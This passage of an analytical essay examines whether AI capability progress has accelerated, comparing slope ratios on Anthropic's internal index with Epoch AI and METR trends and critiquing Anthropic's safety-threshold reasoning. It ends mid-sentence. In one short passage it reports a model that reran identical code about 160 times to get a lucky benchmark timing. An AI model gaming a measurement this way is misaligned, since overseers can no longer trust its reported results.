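The ratio looks stable when models are removed, but moving the breakpoint in the same example changed it from 1.2 to 3.9. A ratio can stay stable through every removal and still depend on the newest model's release date or the choice of breakpoint. Anthropic reports that its ablations confirmed the "relative stability" of the ratio, but says in its conclusion on AI research risks that the size of the bend "varies significantly across dataset and methodological changes". Both can be true if the bend was always present and only its size changed, but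 a safety threshold set at a particular ratio depends on that size.

The walk-forward analysis, which refits the index using only the data available at each earlier release date, can show whether the method favours the newest model. If scores on hard new benchmarks start too high and settle later, each model will look like an acceleration when it comes out but like part of the trend a year later. Comparing Mythos Preview with earlier models as they looked at release would expose this problem, which a comparison with a smoothed historical trend would hide.

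The replay has to exclude everything that analysts learned later. Researchers often test old models on new benchmarks, and including those results would give the old models better-measured scores than they had at the time. A company can also bring later information into the replay by using only the benchmarks it still tracks.

Walk-forward analysis also gives a rough false-alarm rate, but a short history limits how low that rate can go. Anthropic's trend had eight record models up to Opus 4.6. Comparing a model's step with an earlier slope requires at least two earlier models, so there are six ratios before Mythos Preview's. If progress had been steady and each of the seven ratios was equally likely to be the highest, Mythos Preview's would be the highest one time in seven, or 14%. Lowering that chance to 5% would take 19 earlier ratios.

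## Evidence of acceleration across the industry

An industry-wide trend includes more record-setting models than Anthropic's own trend because it counts records set by any developer. It can also show whether a faster rate at one company is part of a wider change.

### The April 2024 break

Ho and colleagues used such a trend and found a break in April 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.95. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a break in the same month on the public index, with a ratio of 1.85.

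Epoch AI used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. It tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend in the trend, fitted two lines that met at each date, and kept the date with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. It then repeatedly resampled the data with replacement and refitted the lines each time to see how much the result varied.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
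|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Epoch AI rounds the speed-up to 90% in its summary. The whole interval for the ratio is above 1, so steady progress is unlikely, but the rate could have risen by only a third, or it could have tripled.

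Epoch AI also compared the two joined lines with a single line on two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which penalise a model for each extra estimated value. Both favoured the two joined lines, by a factor of about 13 on AIC and 6 on BIC. In the random samples, the two joined lines scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

The early data are imprecise. GPT-4's 90% interval in this fit runs from 114.6 to 132.7, nearly as wide as the whole gain before the break. Epoch AI also did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve, so the test doesn't show whether progress changed speed once or had been speeding up all along. The 1.95 and the 1.85 are almost one finding, because both come from Epoch AI's benchmark data and nearly the same method.

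### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested smooth curves as well, in the study *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, and went beyond its own index.

| Measure | What it covers | Trend from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Faster |
| METR's time horizon at 50% success | Software tasks, on a logarithmic scale | Faster |
| Mathematics index | FrontierMath, competition problems and other mathematics tests | Faster |
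| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | Steady |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, a line with one possible bend, a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen smoothly. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem step by step before they answer. The steepest of the five smooth curves was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

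A flexible curve can fit past data well just by following the noise, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the scores of models from the next six months, and recorded the error. Then it added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways and reached the same main conclusions with each. One way fills in daily values between releases so that a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress.

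Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three measures that sped up. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. However, several smoothly steepening curves predicted nearly as well on each individual measure, and Epoch AI says it cannot pin down a precise growth rate. The data up to early 2026 are therefore consistent with both a one-time increase in speed and a rate that kept rising.

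WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions, which would explain the steady trend. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily fail to show a change in slope.

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which are easy to train on because computers can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI therefore warns that AI may have improved less on other tasks. The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the ECI shares inputs with the other two. It would be weaker still if the measures share a flaw, as Lewis suspects in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*.

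### Why the bend comes before reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the April break and after the end of Epoch AI's interval for the break's date. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same puzzle for time horizons, where the faster trend seems to start in February or March 2024 and already includes several non-reasoning models.

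Much of the gap may come from the fitting method. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted one line to the record reasoning models on the public index and another to the record non-reasoning models. Reasoning models gained 14.2 points a year and non-reasoning models 6.4, a ratio of 2.2. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. The 4.7-point difference is a level shift equal to almost nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

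When two fitted lines have to meet, they can't show a sudden jump in level, so the fit bends early instead. If we extend Epoch AI's reasoning line backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. A program that must join the two lines would therefore tend to put the bend several months before September, even if nothing had changed until then.

The non-reasoning models on METR's faster trend are weak evidence for an earlier change, because a model released soon after the trend changes lies close to both the old and new trend lines. The data Epoch AI published with its 2024 break allow a more direct check. The time horizon rose from 8.6 minutes for the best GPT-4 version of November 2023 to 29.6 minutes for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which is not a reasoning model. That is a doubling every 196 days, close to the long-run rate.

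### METR's doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the frontier, depending on where the series starts.

| Start of the series | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days |
| 2023 | 131 days |
| 2024 | 89 days |

Dividing 196 by 89 gives 2.2, but this is not a proper slope ratio because the long series also includes the recent models. Estimates that split the data differ widely. Epoch AI fits joined lines and finds a 40% speed-up in October 2024, while the drop in doubling time from 7 to 4 months that Ho and colleagues use is a 75% speed-up.

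The measured rate of progress also depends on the set of tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In the new version, GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320 minutes. The average doubling time between the two models therefore fell from 171 to 151 days, about 13% more doublings per year, although the models had not changed.

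In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. A series that doubles every 89 days goes through about eight doublings in two years, so the correction would lengthen that doubling time by only about four days.

Later results didn't shorten the doubling time much. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a collection of charts with METR's data up to April 2026, gives 129 days for the series since 2023, compared with 131 in January. The newest point on that chart, at roughly 17 hours, is above the 16-hour limit of what METR considers reliable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at a 50% success rate but on or just below it at 80%.

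### Has the rate risen again since 2024?

Todd wrote in spring 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Outside estimates put the model at about 161 on the public index, which Todd considered slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models is at 159.5 on the model's release date, so Mythos Preview was roughly on the industry trend, though well above Anthropic's own trend. A reader of the post pointed out that the estimate was converted from Anthropic's scores, so it is not a separate measurement.

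Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases also landed above trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's trend line in April and Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 above it in June, but both models were used to fit that line. GPT-6 Astra is a fairer test because Epoch AI fitted the line before Astra was released. The line predicted a score of 165.3 for 3 September 2026, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch AI's page on Astra lists a score of 167.

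Astra's score fits the steady trend, but the result depends on the date of the check. No model had set a record since Fable 5 in June, so on 2 September the frontier was almost 3 points below the trend line. An analyst could have seen a slowdown that day and then a model above the trend a day later.

We can look for a second change in speed by splitting the 13 record models in Epoch AI's reasoning series, plus Astra, at several points. The slopes below come from a separate straight line for each segment, with the breakpoint model included in both.

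| Breakpoint | Early slope (points per year) | Late slope (points per year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.0 | 16.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 12.6 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 13.1 | 16.9 | 1.3 |

All three ratios are above 1, but the evidence for a break is thin. The Chow test gives its largest F, 5.4, when the late segment starts at GPT-5 Pro. That would be significant if the date had been chosen in advance (p-value of about 0.03), but a search across dates requires an F of about 5.9, and a higher one with only 14 models. The data are consistent with either a steady rate since September 2024 or a modest further rise.

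METR reached a similar figure using a different method. According to Globaia, it reported in November 2026 that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR added other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. The industry as a whole therefore seems to have sped up much less than Anthropic, if it sped up at all.

The newest scores are harder to compare with earlier ones because they come from Epoch AI's new Bayesian method. Globaia's chart from November 2026 puts GPT-4 at 122 instead of about 126. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on that chart, 174, but subtracting Astra's 167 from it would mix two editions of the index.

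Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 anchor the scale in both editions, so we can measure gains from GPT-5 on either one. On the new edition, the index rose 24 points from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 in about 15 months, or 19 points a year. On the older edition, it rose 15.8 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra. The index rose 17.7 points a year between the two anchor models, but that period includes the one-off jump of September 2024. Fable 5.2 might be the start of faster growth, but one model on a new edition isn't enough to establish that.

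A higher index score also doesn't guarantee a matching gain in everyday work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None of the models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Two S-curves and a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They used 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025.

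They first fitted a single S-shaped logistic curve to the time horizons. Such a curve steepens until its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, and then flattens. The best fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, which implies growth had already begun to slow.

They also fitted a model with two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

$$h(t)=\gamma_1\,b(t)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(t)\big)$$

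Here $h$ is the time horizon of a model released at time $t$, $b$ is base capability, and $r$ is reasoning capability, which counts as zero for non-reasoning models. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each part contributes. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

Because the two parts multiply, the second can take over as the first flattens, and their product can look like one unbroken exponential. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. The product keeps growing until the last curve passes its inflection point, then levels off. On this account, the steady exponential on METR's chart came from one new technology arriving as the gains from another flattened, and it will end unless a third arrives.

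The single S-curve fitted the 15 models much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison is biased towards the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted it to the time horizons themselves, so the newest and longest ones dominated the fit. METR fitted its line to the logarithms, which gives a 10% error the same weight for an old model as for a new one. The S-curve also has one more adjustable value than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

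Newer models have already risen above the single S-curve. Around the curve's inflection point, METR measured time horizons of 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 for Grok 4 in July. The curve was therefore at about 100 minutes in June, and because the inflection point is halfway up, its ceiling must be near 200. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the fit, and METR measured it at 289 minutes on the older set of tasks. The 95% interval ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so this result alone doesn't refute the curve. Opus 4.6 followed with 719 minutes on the newer set. The change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by a factor of about 1.6, but dividing 719 by that factor still gives about 450 minutes, far above the ceiling.

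The two-part model is harder to test because it predicts nearly the same growth as METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026. Both forecasts were already too low by April 2026, when METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes would have given a little over 4 hours by then.

METR's tasks can't show what happened after July because the frontier has passed the range they measure reliably, but the public index offers an indirect test. In the two-part model, reasoning is at half its ceiling on 6 June 2026, so it can add less than one more doubling of the time horizon, and base capability has little growth left. A doubling has corresponded to about 5 points on the index. The index gained 4.5 points between Fable 5 on 9 June and Astra on 3 September, which would use up most of the remaining growth the two-part model allows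 in three months. Fable 5.2 then raised the record further.

This counts against a plateau in mid-2026, but the link between index points and doublings comes from earlier models and may no longer hold. The evidence is also consistent with the broader idea of stacked S-curves, because a new technology could have started a third curve. Ge and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning will come. Unless such a breakthrough can be identified in advance, their model can explain continued growth afterwards but can't predict when it will stop.

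## Anthropic's capability trend, model by model

METR's comparison suggests that Anthropic has sped up more than the rest of the industry, but a single ratio doesn't show when that happened or whether it has lasted. In April 2026 nobody could tell, because Claude Mythos Preview was the only model clearly above Anthropic's old trend. By the end of July, the AECI included four more Anthropic models.

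| Model | System card | Evaluations | AECI | Anthropic's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 25 | about 161 (read off a chart) | Above the old trend, slope ratio 1.86 to 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 25 | 1.0 point above the old line | On the old trend |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Between April and June | 11 | 155.5 | Not a record, ratios unchanged |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 67 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | New record, no further acceleration |
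| Claude Opus 5 | July | 40 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | Above the old trend, not counted as a record |

The third column counts the evaluations behind each model's score, and the brackets show 95% intervals. Not every release has an AECI score. The card for Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model from the end of June, has no AECI section, and Anthropic says the model does not advance its capability frontier. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic's summary describes the model's ability to speed up the company's own research as "in line with current trends". This judgment is about research, so it could hold even if the index had jumped or stalled.

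### Comparing scores across system cards

Mythos Preview's score is different in each card that reports one, at about 161 on the April chart, 158.3 in the Opus 4.8 card and 158.9 in the Mythos 5 card. The last figure is for the model's highest-scoring snapshot (a version saved during training). Such shifts come from refitting the index, and Anthropic describes them as well within its error bars.

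The shifts are still as large as the gains the index is supposed to measure. Mythos 5's score of 161.3 is 2.4 points above 158.9, which comes from the same fit, but comparing it with the April figure of 161 would suggest that Anthropic made almost no progress in two months.

One possible reason for the fall is that the April score was too high, because the method can overrate the first model that does well on new benchmarks. A different mix of benchmarks or an error in reading the chart could also explain the fall.

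The gaps between models have changed less than the scores themselves. Mythos Preview was about 4.5 points ahead of Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's April figures, and 4.2 points ahead on the smaller set of 11 evaluations used for Opus 4.8.

### How Anthropic's reading changed

In April, Anthropic concluded that its capability trajectory had bent upward in the period before Mythos Preview, but said it did not know whether the change would continue with future models.

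The figures Anthropic published with Opus 4.7 nine days later imply a smaller bend. They put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year. If the late line starts where the old line stood on Opus 4.6's release date, scores rose 5.8 points more in 61 days than they would have at the old rate, which gives a slope ratio of about 3.6. The highest ratio in the April card was 4.3. Small revisions to the old scores are probably enough to explain the difference.

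Anthropic did no new trend analysis for Opus 4.8, which was weaker than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was the first model to surpass Mythos Preview, so it was the first real test of whether progress was accelerating. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 lies about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview did. The company argues that if Mythos Preview had begun an acceleration in which each model's gains feed into the next, Mythos 5 should have been further above the line. It concludes that its models are still on the trend they have followed since Claude 3 Opus, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump".

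Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic mentions a "similarly-sized jump", which refers to Mythos 5's distance from the old trend line. It can't mean a second jump from Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than that model.

Anthropic also changed its chart. The April version showed three two-piece fits with their slope ratios. The June version shows one line, fitted to the record models before Mythos Preview, and the text of the AECI section gives no new ratio, although Mythos 5 had joined the record models. In effect, Anthropic switched from the slope ratio to the distance above the old trend. That is a reasonable way to tell a jump from a faster rate, but it left outsiders without an updated slope ratio.

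In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was the first model of its class to score above the old trend. The company does not think this shows a further change in slope, but it calls the evidence "not conclusive" and says it will keep monitoring.

### Which models count as records

The record rule excluded Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 from the slope ratio, although both were evidence that Anthropic's methods still produced models on the old trend line.

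The size of the jump determines how long the rule excludes models on the old trend. That trend would have taken about five months to make up Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points, so a model exactly on it could not have set a record until about the second week of September. Mythos 5 set a higher record, which pushed that date into November. Until then, the late segment could contain only models at the new, higher level.

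An unchanged ratio is therefore not fresh confirmation that progress is still fast, because a run of on-trend releases would also leave it unchanged.

Opus 5 scored 162.1, the highest score Anthropic had measured, but Anthropic plotted it as a non-frontier model and did not update the slope ratios. Anthropic's stated reason is that the score is statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. That is true, since the scores differ by 0.8 points and each interval is more than 8 points wide. But the intervals for Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview also overlap, from 157.3 to 162.8, and Anthropic counted Mythos 5 as a new record. In April, Anthropic had said only that it ignores models that do not "monotonically advance the frontier", and Opus 5 did advance it by point estimate.

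Leaving out Opus 5 makes the acceleration look larger. Opus 5 came out about six weeks after Mythos 5 and scored only slightly higher, so including it would flatten the late segment. In the worked example from the section on calculating the ratio, which uses Opus 4.6 as the breakpoint, the ratio is 2.4 with Mythos 5 added and 1.8 with Opus 5 added as well.

Anthropic could still make the rule clearer. It already refits the index 100 times on random sets of benchmarks, so it could count a new model as a record if the model comes out ahead in more than a certain share of those refits, fixed in advance. Without such a threshold, the company decides case by case after seeing the score.

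### A jump or a steeper slope

If Mythos Preview marked a level shift, new record models should stay about as far above the old line as it was. If the rate of progress has risen, they should move further above the line. If Mythos Preview was an outlier, the next models should return to the old line.

The table shows how far above or below Mythos Preview later models should be under each explanation. The two steeper slopes, 28.8 and 67.4 points a year, come from the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, which read them off Anthropic's April chart for breakpoints at Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

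| Explanation | Mythos 5, 9 June | Opus 5, late July |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier, back to the old line | −3.5 | −1.8 |
| Level shift, then 13.6 points a year | +2.3 | +4.0 |
| Steeper slope of 28.8 points a year | +5.0 | +8.5 |
| Steeper slope of 67.4 points a year | +11.6 | +19.9 |
| Measured | +2.4 | +3.2 |

Both measured gains are closest to what the level shift predicts. From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, the index rose at 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old rate. The figure for Opus 5 assumes that Mythos Preview's score did not change between the June and July fits. Mythos 5's score was the same in both, so a large change in Mythos Preview's score is unlikely.

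The match looks better than the data justify. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the published intervals for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 put the change between about −3 and +7 points. That range rules out the slope of 67.4 but not the slope of 28.8, which is about twice the old rate. For Opus 5 the range is −2.5 to +9.1, which again rules out only the steepest slope.

The comparison is also biased slightly towards the level shift, because Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with the best of several snapshots of Mythos Preview, which probably overstates the older model's score. If Mythos Preview's true score was one point lower, the gain was 3.4 points and the rate was about 20 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate.

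Adding Mythos 5 to the worked example shows how the slope ratio responds to a level shift. The example places Mythos 5 at 163.4, which is 2.4 points above Mythos Preview's April score, to avoid mixing two fits.

| Breakpoint | Slope ratio up to Mythos Preview | Slope ratio with Mythos 5 added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | 0.9 |

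With a breakpoint before the jump, the ratio stays well above 1, although one ordinary step has already lowered it. With the breakpoint at Mythos Preview, the jump falls in the early segment, the late segment contains only the step to Mythos 5, and the ratio drops to 0.9, a figure that rests on only two models. If the rate had really risen to 28.8 points a year, this ratio would be about 1.8. A slope ratio can therefore reveal a level shift if the analyst moves the breakpoint past the jump and waits for enough models to follow.

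Anthropic's June argument rules out less than it seems to, because the company tested for compounding, where the distance from the old trend line grows faster and faster. A rate that rose once and then stayed constant would also widen the distance, but over two months it would add only about 2.6 points more than a level shift, which is too small a difference for the index to detect.

Repeated jumps can also add up to a faster rate. One 5.8-point jump each year, on top of the old 13.6 points a year, would raise the long-run rate to 19.4, or 1.4 times the old rate. Two such jumps a year would nearly double the old rate. Calling Mythos Preview a level shift is therefore only reassuring if similar jumps remain rare. Even a single jump matters for safety work, because this one brought Anthropic to a level of capability about five months earlier than its old trend implied.

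The scores up to July favour a single jump in level, but METR's November 2026 figure of 1.9 suggests that something more happened afterwards. That figure covers the period since October 2025, about 13 months. One jump of 5.8 points halfway through such a period, with steady progress before and after it, would give a fitted ratio of about 1.6, or 1.4 if the rate is measured from end to end. The difference could come from a second jump, a faster underlying rate, or a starting point that happened to lie below the old line, as Opus 4.5 does in the worked example.

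### A check outside the index

Anthropic still runs some of the tasks that it once used to rule out strong AI research skills, and the scores allow a partial check. Mythos Preview had gained 0.61 doublings over Opus 4.6 at speeding up code that trains a language model. Anthropic then found that it had run the test on different processors at different times, so it repeated the runs. The corrected scores were 60.8 for Mythos Preview and 69.6 for Mythos 5, a gain of only 0.20 doublings over almost the same number of weeks as the earlier gain.

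That pattern fits a jump followed by slower progress, but the task may be running out of room for improvement. For Opus 5, Anthropic added a harder version that starts from code already optimized for speed. On the easier version, Opus 5 scored about the same as Mythos 5 (68.5 against 69.6). On the harder one, it scored 14.2 against Mythos 5's 8.4, a gain of 0.76 doublings in about six weeks.

But Opus 5 did worse than Mythos 5 at writing a new compiler (80.9% of complex tests passed, against 85.3%) and at forecasting time series. These results don't show a general leap, though an index that relies on easy tests could have missed part of Opus 5's improvement.

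### What outside analysts made of Mythos Preview

Forecasting AI Futures gave the most dramatic outside interpretation, estimating over eight months of progress in two months. This matches the top of Anthropic's slope-ratio range, since 4.3 times the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is 8.6 months. The bottom of the range, 1.86, would give less than four months.

The newsletter also described a scenario in which the pace continued, with METR's time horizon doubling every month from Mythos Preview onwards. The scenario ignored the possibility that Mythos Preview was an outlier. At the earlier rate of about 5 index points per doubling, the AECI would have gained about 10 points by Mythos 5 and nearly 18 by Opus 5. It actually rose by 2.4 and 3.2 points, respectively.

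Part of the problem was that most of the analysis in Forecasting AI Futures predated Opus 4.7, as the newsletter's author explained when a reader pointed out that the model had continued the old linear trend. The reader suggested that Mythos Preview had therefore not sped up Anthropic's research enough to change the Opus models, and the author accepted this as a good point. That inference goes a little too far, because Opus 4.7 came out only nine days after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for just seven weeks. Any help Mythos Preview gave to research would show up mainly in later models.

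The newsletter also included a guess, based on Mythos Preview's results on Anthropic's research tasks, that the model's time horizon was above 40 hours. METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long, so the guess remains untested.

Every outside analysis from April had to take its scores from a chart. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, calls the chart "pretty but hard to read". The consultant extracted the scores by hand and used them to predict time horizons for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Anthropic has since printed the scores for its new models as numbers, which removes the error of reading them off a chart from later comparisons.

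Opus 4.7 was on the old trend line, and thezvi's review took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above trend because it was larger. If size produced the jump, smaller models should have stayed on the old line. Opus 4.8 did, but *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's system card in the same newsletter, describes Opus 5 as the first Opus model on the Mythos trend line and mentions that it costs half as much. Unless Opus 5 is much larger than earlier Opus models, size alone no longer explains the higher level. Anthropic seems to have reached that level with a cheaper class of model within about 15 weeks.

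### Why the public index shows no jump

Outside estimates put Mythos Preview close to the industry trend on the public index, while Anthropic put it 5.8 points above the trend for Claude models. Both can be right because the industry trend follows the best model from any developer.

Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models rises by 14.2 points a year and Anthropic's old trend by 13.6, so the two lines are almost parallel, but Anthropic's is lower. If Mythos Preview scored 161 and was 5.8 points above Anthropic's line, that line was at about 155 on the model's release date, while the industry line was at 159.5. Taken at face value, Anthropic's earlier models were three or four months behind the industry's leaders, and most of the jump closed that gap. The lower ratio that METR found after adding other companies' models is consistent with this, because a company that catches up shows a jump in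 its own trend but barely moves the industry's.

Anthropic's scores may not be directly comparable with Epoch AI's, though. A day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic revised the section so that readers would not confuse its version of the index with the public one. The July card confirms that Anthropic sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, as Epoch AI does. But Epoch AI also uses a second anchor, GPT-5, to set the size of a point, and Anthropic's description mentions no equivalent. Mythos Preview scores about 31 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a 10% difference in point size would move its score by about 3 points, which is most of the apparent gap between the two lines.

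The benchmarks differ too. If Anthropic's private tests favour the skills that improved most, such as long programming tasks, the AECI would show a bigger jump than a mix of public benchmarks.

Claude Fable 5's public score, which was 0.5 points above Epoch AI's line in June, may understate what Anthropic has built. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but Anthropic added filters that send many cybersecurity and biology requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. On benchmarks that trigger these filters, Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8.

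## Causes of a faster rate, and its use in safety thresholds

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its capability trend had steepened, but added that the measurement does not show why. The cause matters because one unusually large training run produces a single jump in capability, while AI systems that do more of the research could speed up the development of every later model.

Todd considered five explanations for why Mythos Preview was above the old trend. The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with its rivals. Anthropic could have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, or the model could have learned general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks. AI could also have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive. Todd thought chance, catching up and extra compute were the most plausible, but did not rule out the others.

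### A larger training run

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses published estimates of how capability responds to training compute. On the public index, a model gains about 4.5 points each time its training compute doubles (about 6.5 points per 2.7-fold increase).

Mythos Preview costs about five times more to use, which Todd takes as a sign that the model is about five times larger. If its training compute also rose fivefold, that alone would add about 10.5 points, more than the entire 9-point gain over Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend line, and a training run about 2.4 times as large as that trend implied would have been enough to explain the gap.

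This calculation is rough because price is weak evidence about training compute, and a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on the public one. The cheaper Claude Opus 5 also suggests that model size isn't the only cause, unless Anthropic used a larger model to help train it.

Better AI can lead to extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which a more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips to train a better model. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, according to Todd. This loop could make capabilities grow faster without any AI system doing research, so it doesn't count as AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a faster rate due to AI doing AI research.

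### New training methods

The best-documented cause of a faster rate is reinforcement learning on reasoning. A model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. This method produced the reasoning models, whose separate, steeper trend on the public index makes the cause fairly easy to identify. Outsiders cannot trace Mythos Preview's gains to a method in the same way because Anthropic has not disclosed which methods were new.

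A new method can produce a lasting rise in the rate of progress or a jump that soon runs out. Todd mentions a common argument for a lasting rise, which is that a model that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for tasks that take weeks should also manage tasks that take months. A reader of the post disagreed, arguing that a junior programmer who can finish a task of several weeks can't necessarily lead a project of several years.

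### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress caused by automating research. The slope ratios for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so the trend alone did not settle whether the rate had doubled. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. It gave four reasons, which it called independent, concerning who made the advances, the timing of the measurement, the limited effect of productivity on progress, and early claims about the model's research.

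Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from interviews with the researchers who made the advances. They confirmed that they had worked without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company concedes that this is the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information, but its section on external testing contains no verdict from them on this point. The claim covers only "the gains we can identify", so it is unclear how much of the bend those gains explain.

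Outsiders can at least check that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 19 days before it gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview. Unless the staff had been using Opus 4.6 long before its release, most of the AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from weaker models.

Anthropic argues that the slope measures progress up to Mythos Preview, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview will do next. If AI caused the bend, Anthropic writes, an earlier model was responsible. That is true, but it isn't evidence that AI didn't cause the bend. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls the reasoning backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should do so even more. Redwood Research considers this a minor to moderate problem. Anyone can check this argument,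 since it depends on logic and not on private data.

Anthropic also looked into staff reports from the first weeks of internal use that Mythos Preview had made several major research contributions on its own. The claims turned out to be weaker than they first seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit.

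Anthropic acknowledges a selection effect, because it followed up positive claims and so would have missed cases in which staff overlooked the model's contribution. The claims also date from after the model existed, so they are evidence about its effect on later models, not about what caused the bend. Outsiders can't check them, because Anthropic has not described the individual cases.

Anthropic's overall decision that Mythos Preview was below the threshold relied more on daily experience. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In one of the failures Anthropic published, the model had been speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky timing.

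Outside testers gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. However, the problem had a clear goal and quick feedback, which made it easier to automate than most research. The model also had little time and tended to draw overconfident conclusions.

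### From productivity to progress

The remaining reason rests on a survey in which technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them, on average, about 4× as productive as they would be with no AI help. Anthropic argued that this would speed up overall progress by less than 2×, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress this way would take a productivity gain of about 40×.

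Redwood Research objects to both numbers. A gain of 4× could mean that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that the gain by that definition is about 1.55×. A gain of 4× could also mean that the tasks people do now would take four times as long without AI, which is much less impressive because people use AI for many low-value tasks they would otherwise skip. Anthropic did not publish the survey question, so outsiders don't know which meaning the staff had in mind.

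To convert productivity into progress, Redwood Research uses a simple formula. If compute for experiments stays the same, it becomes:

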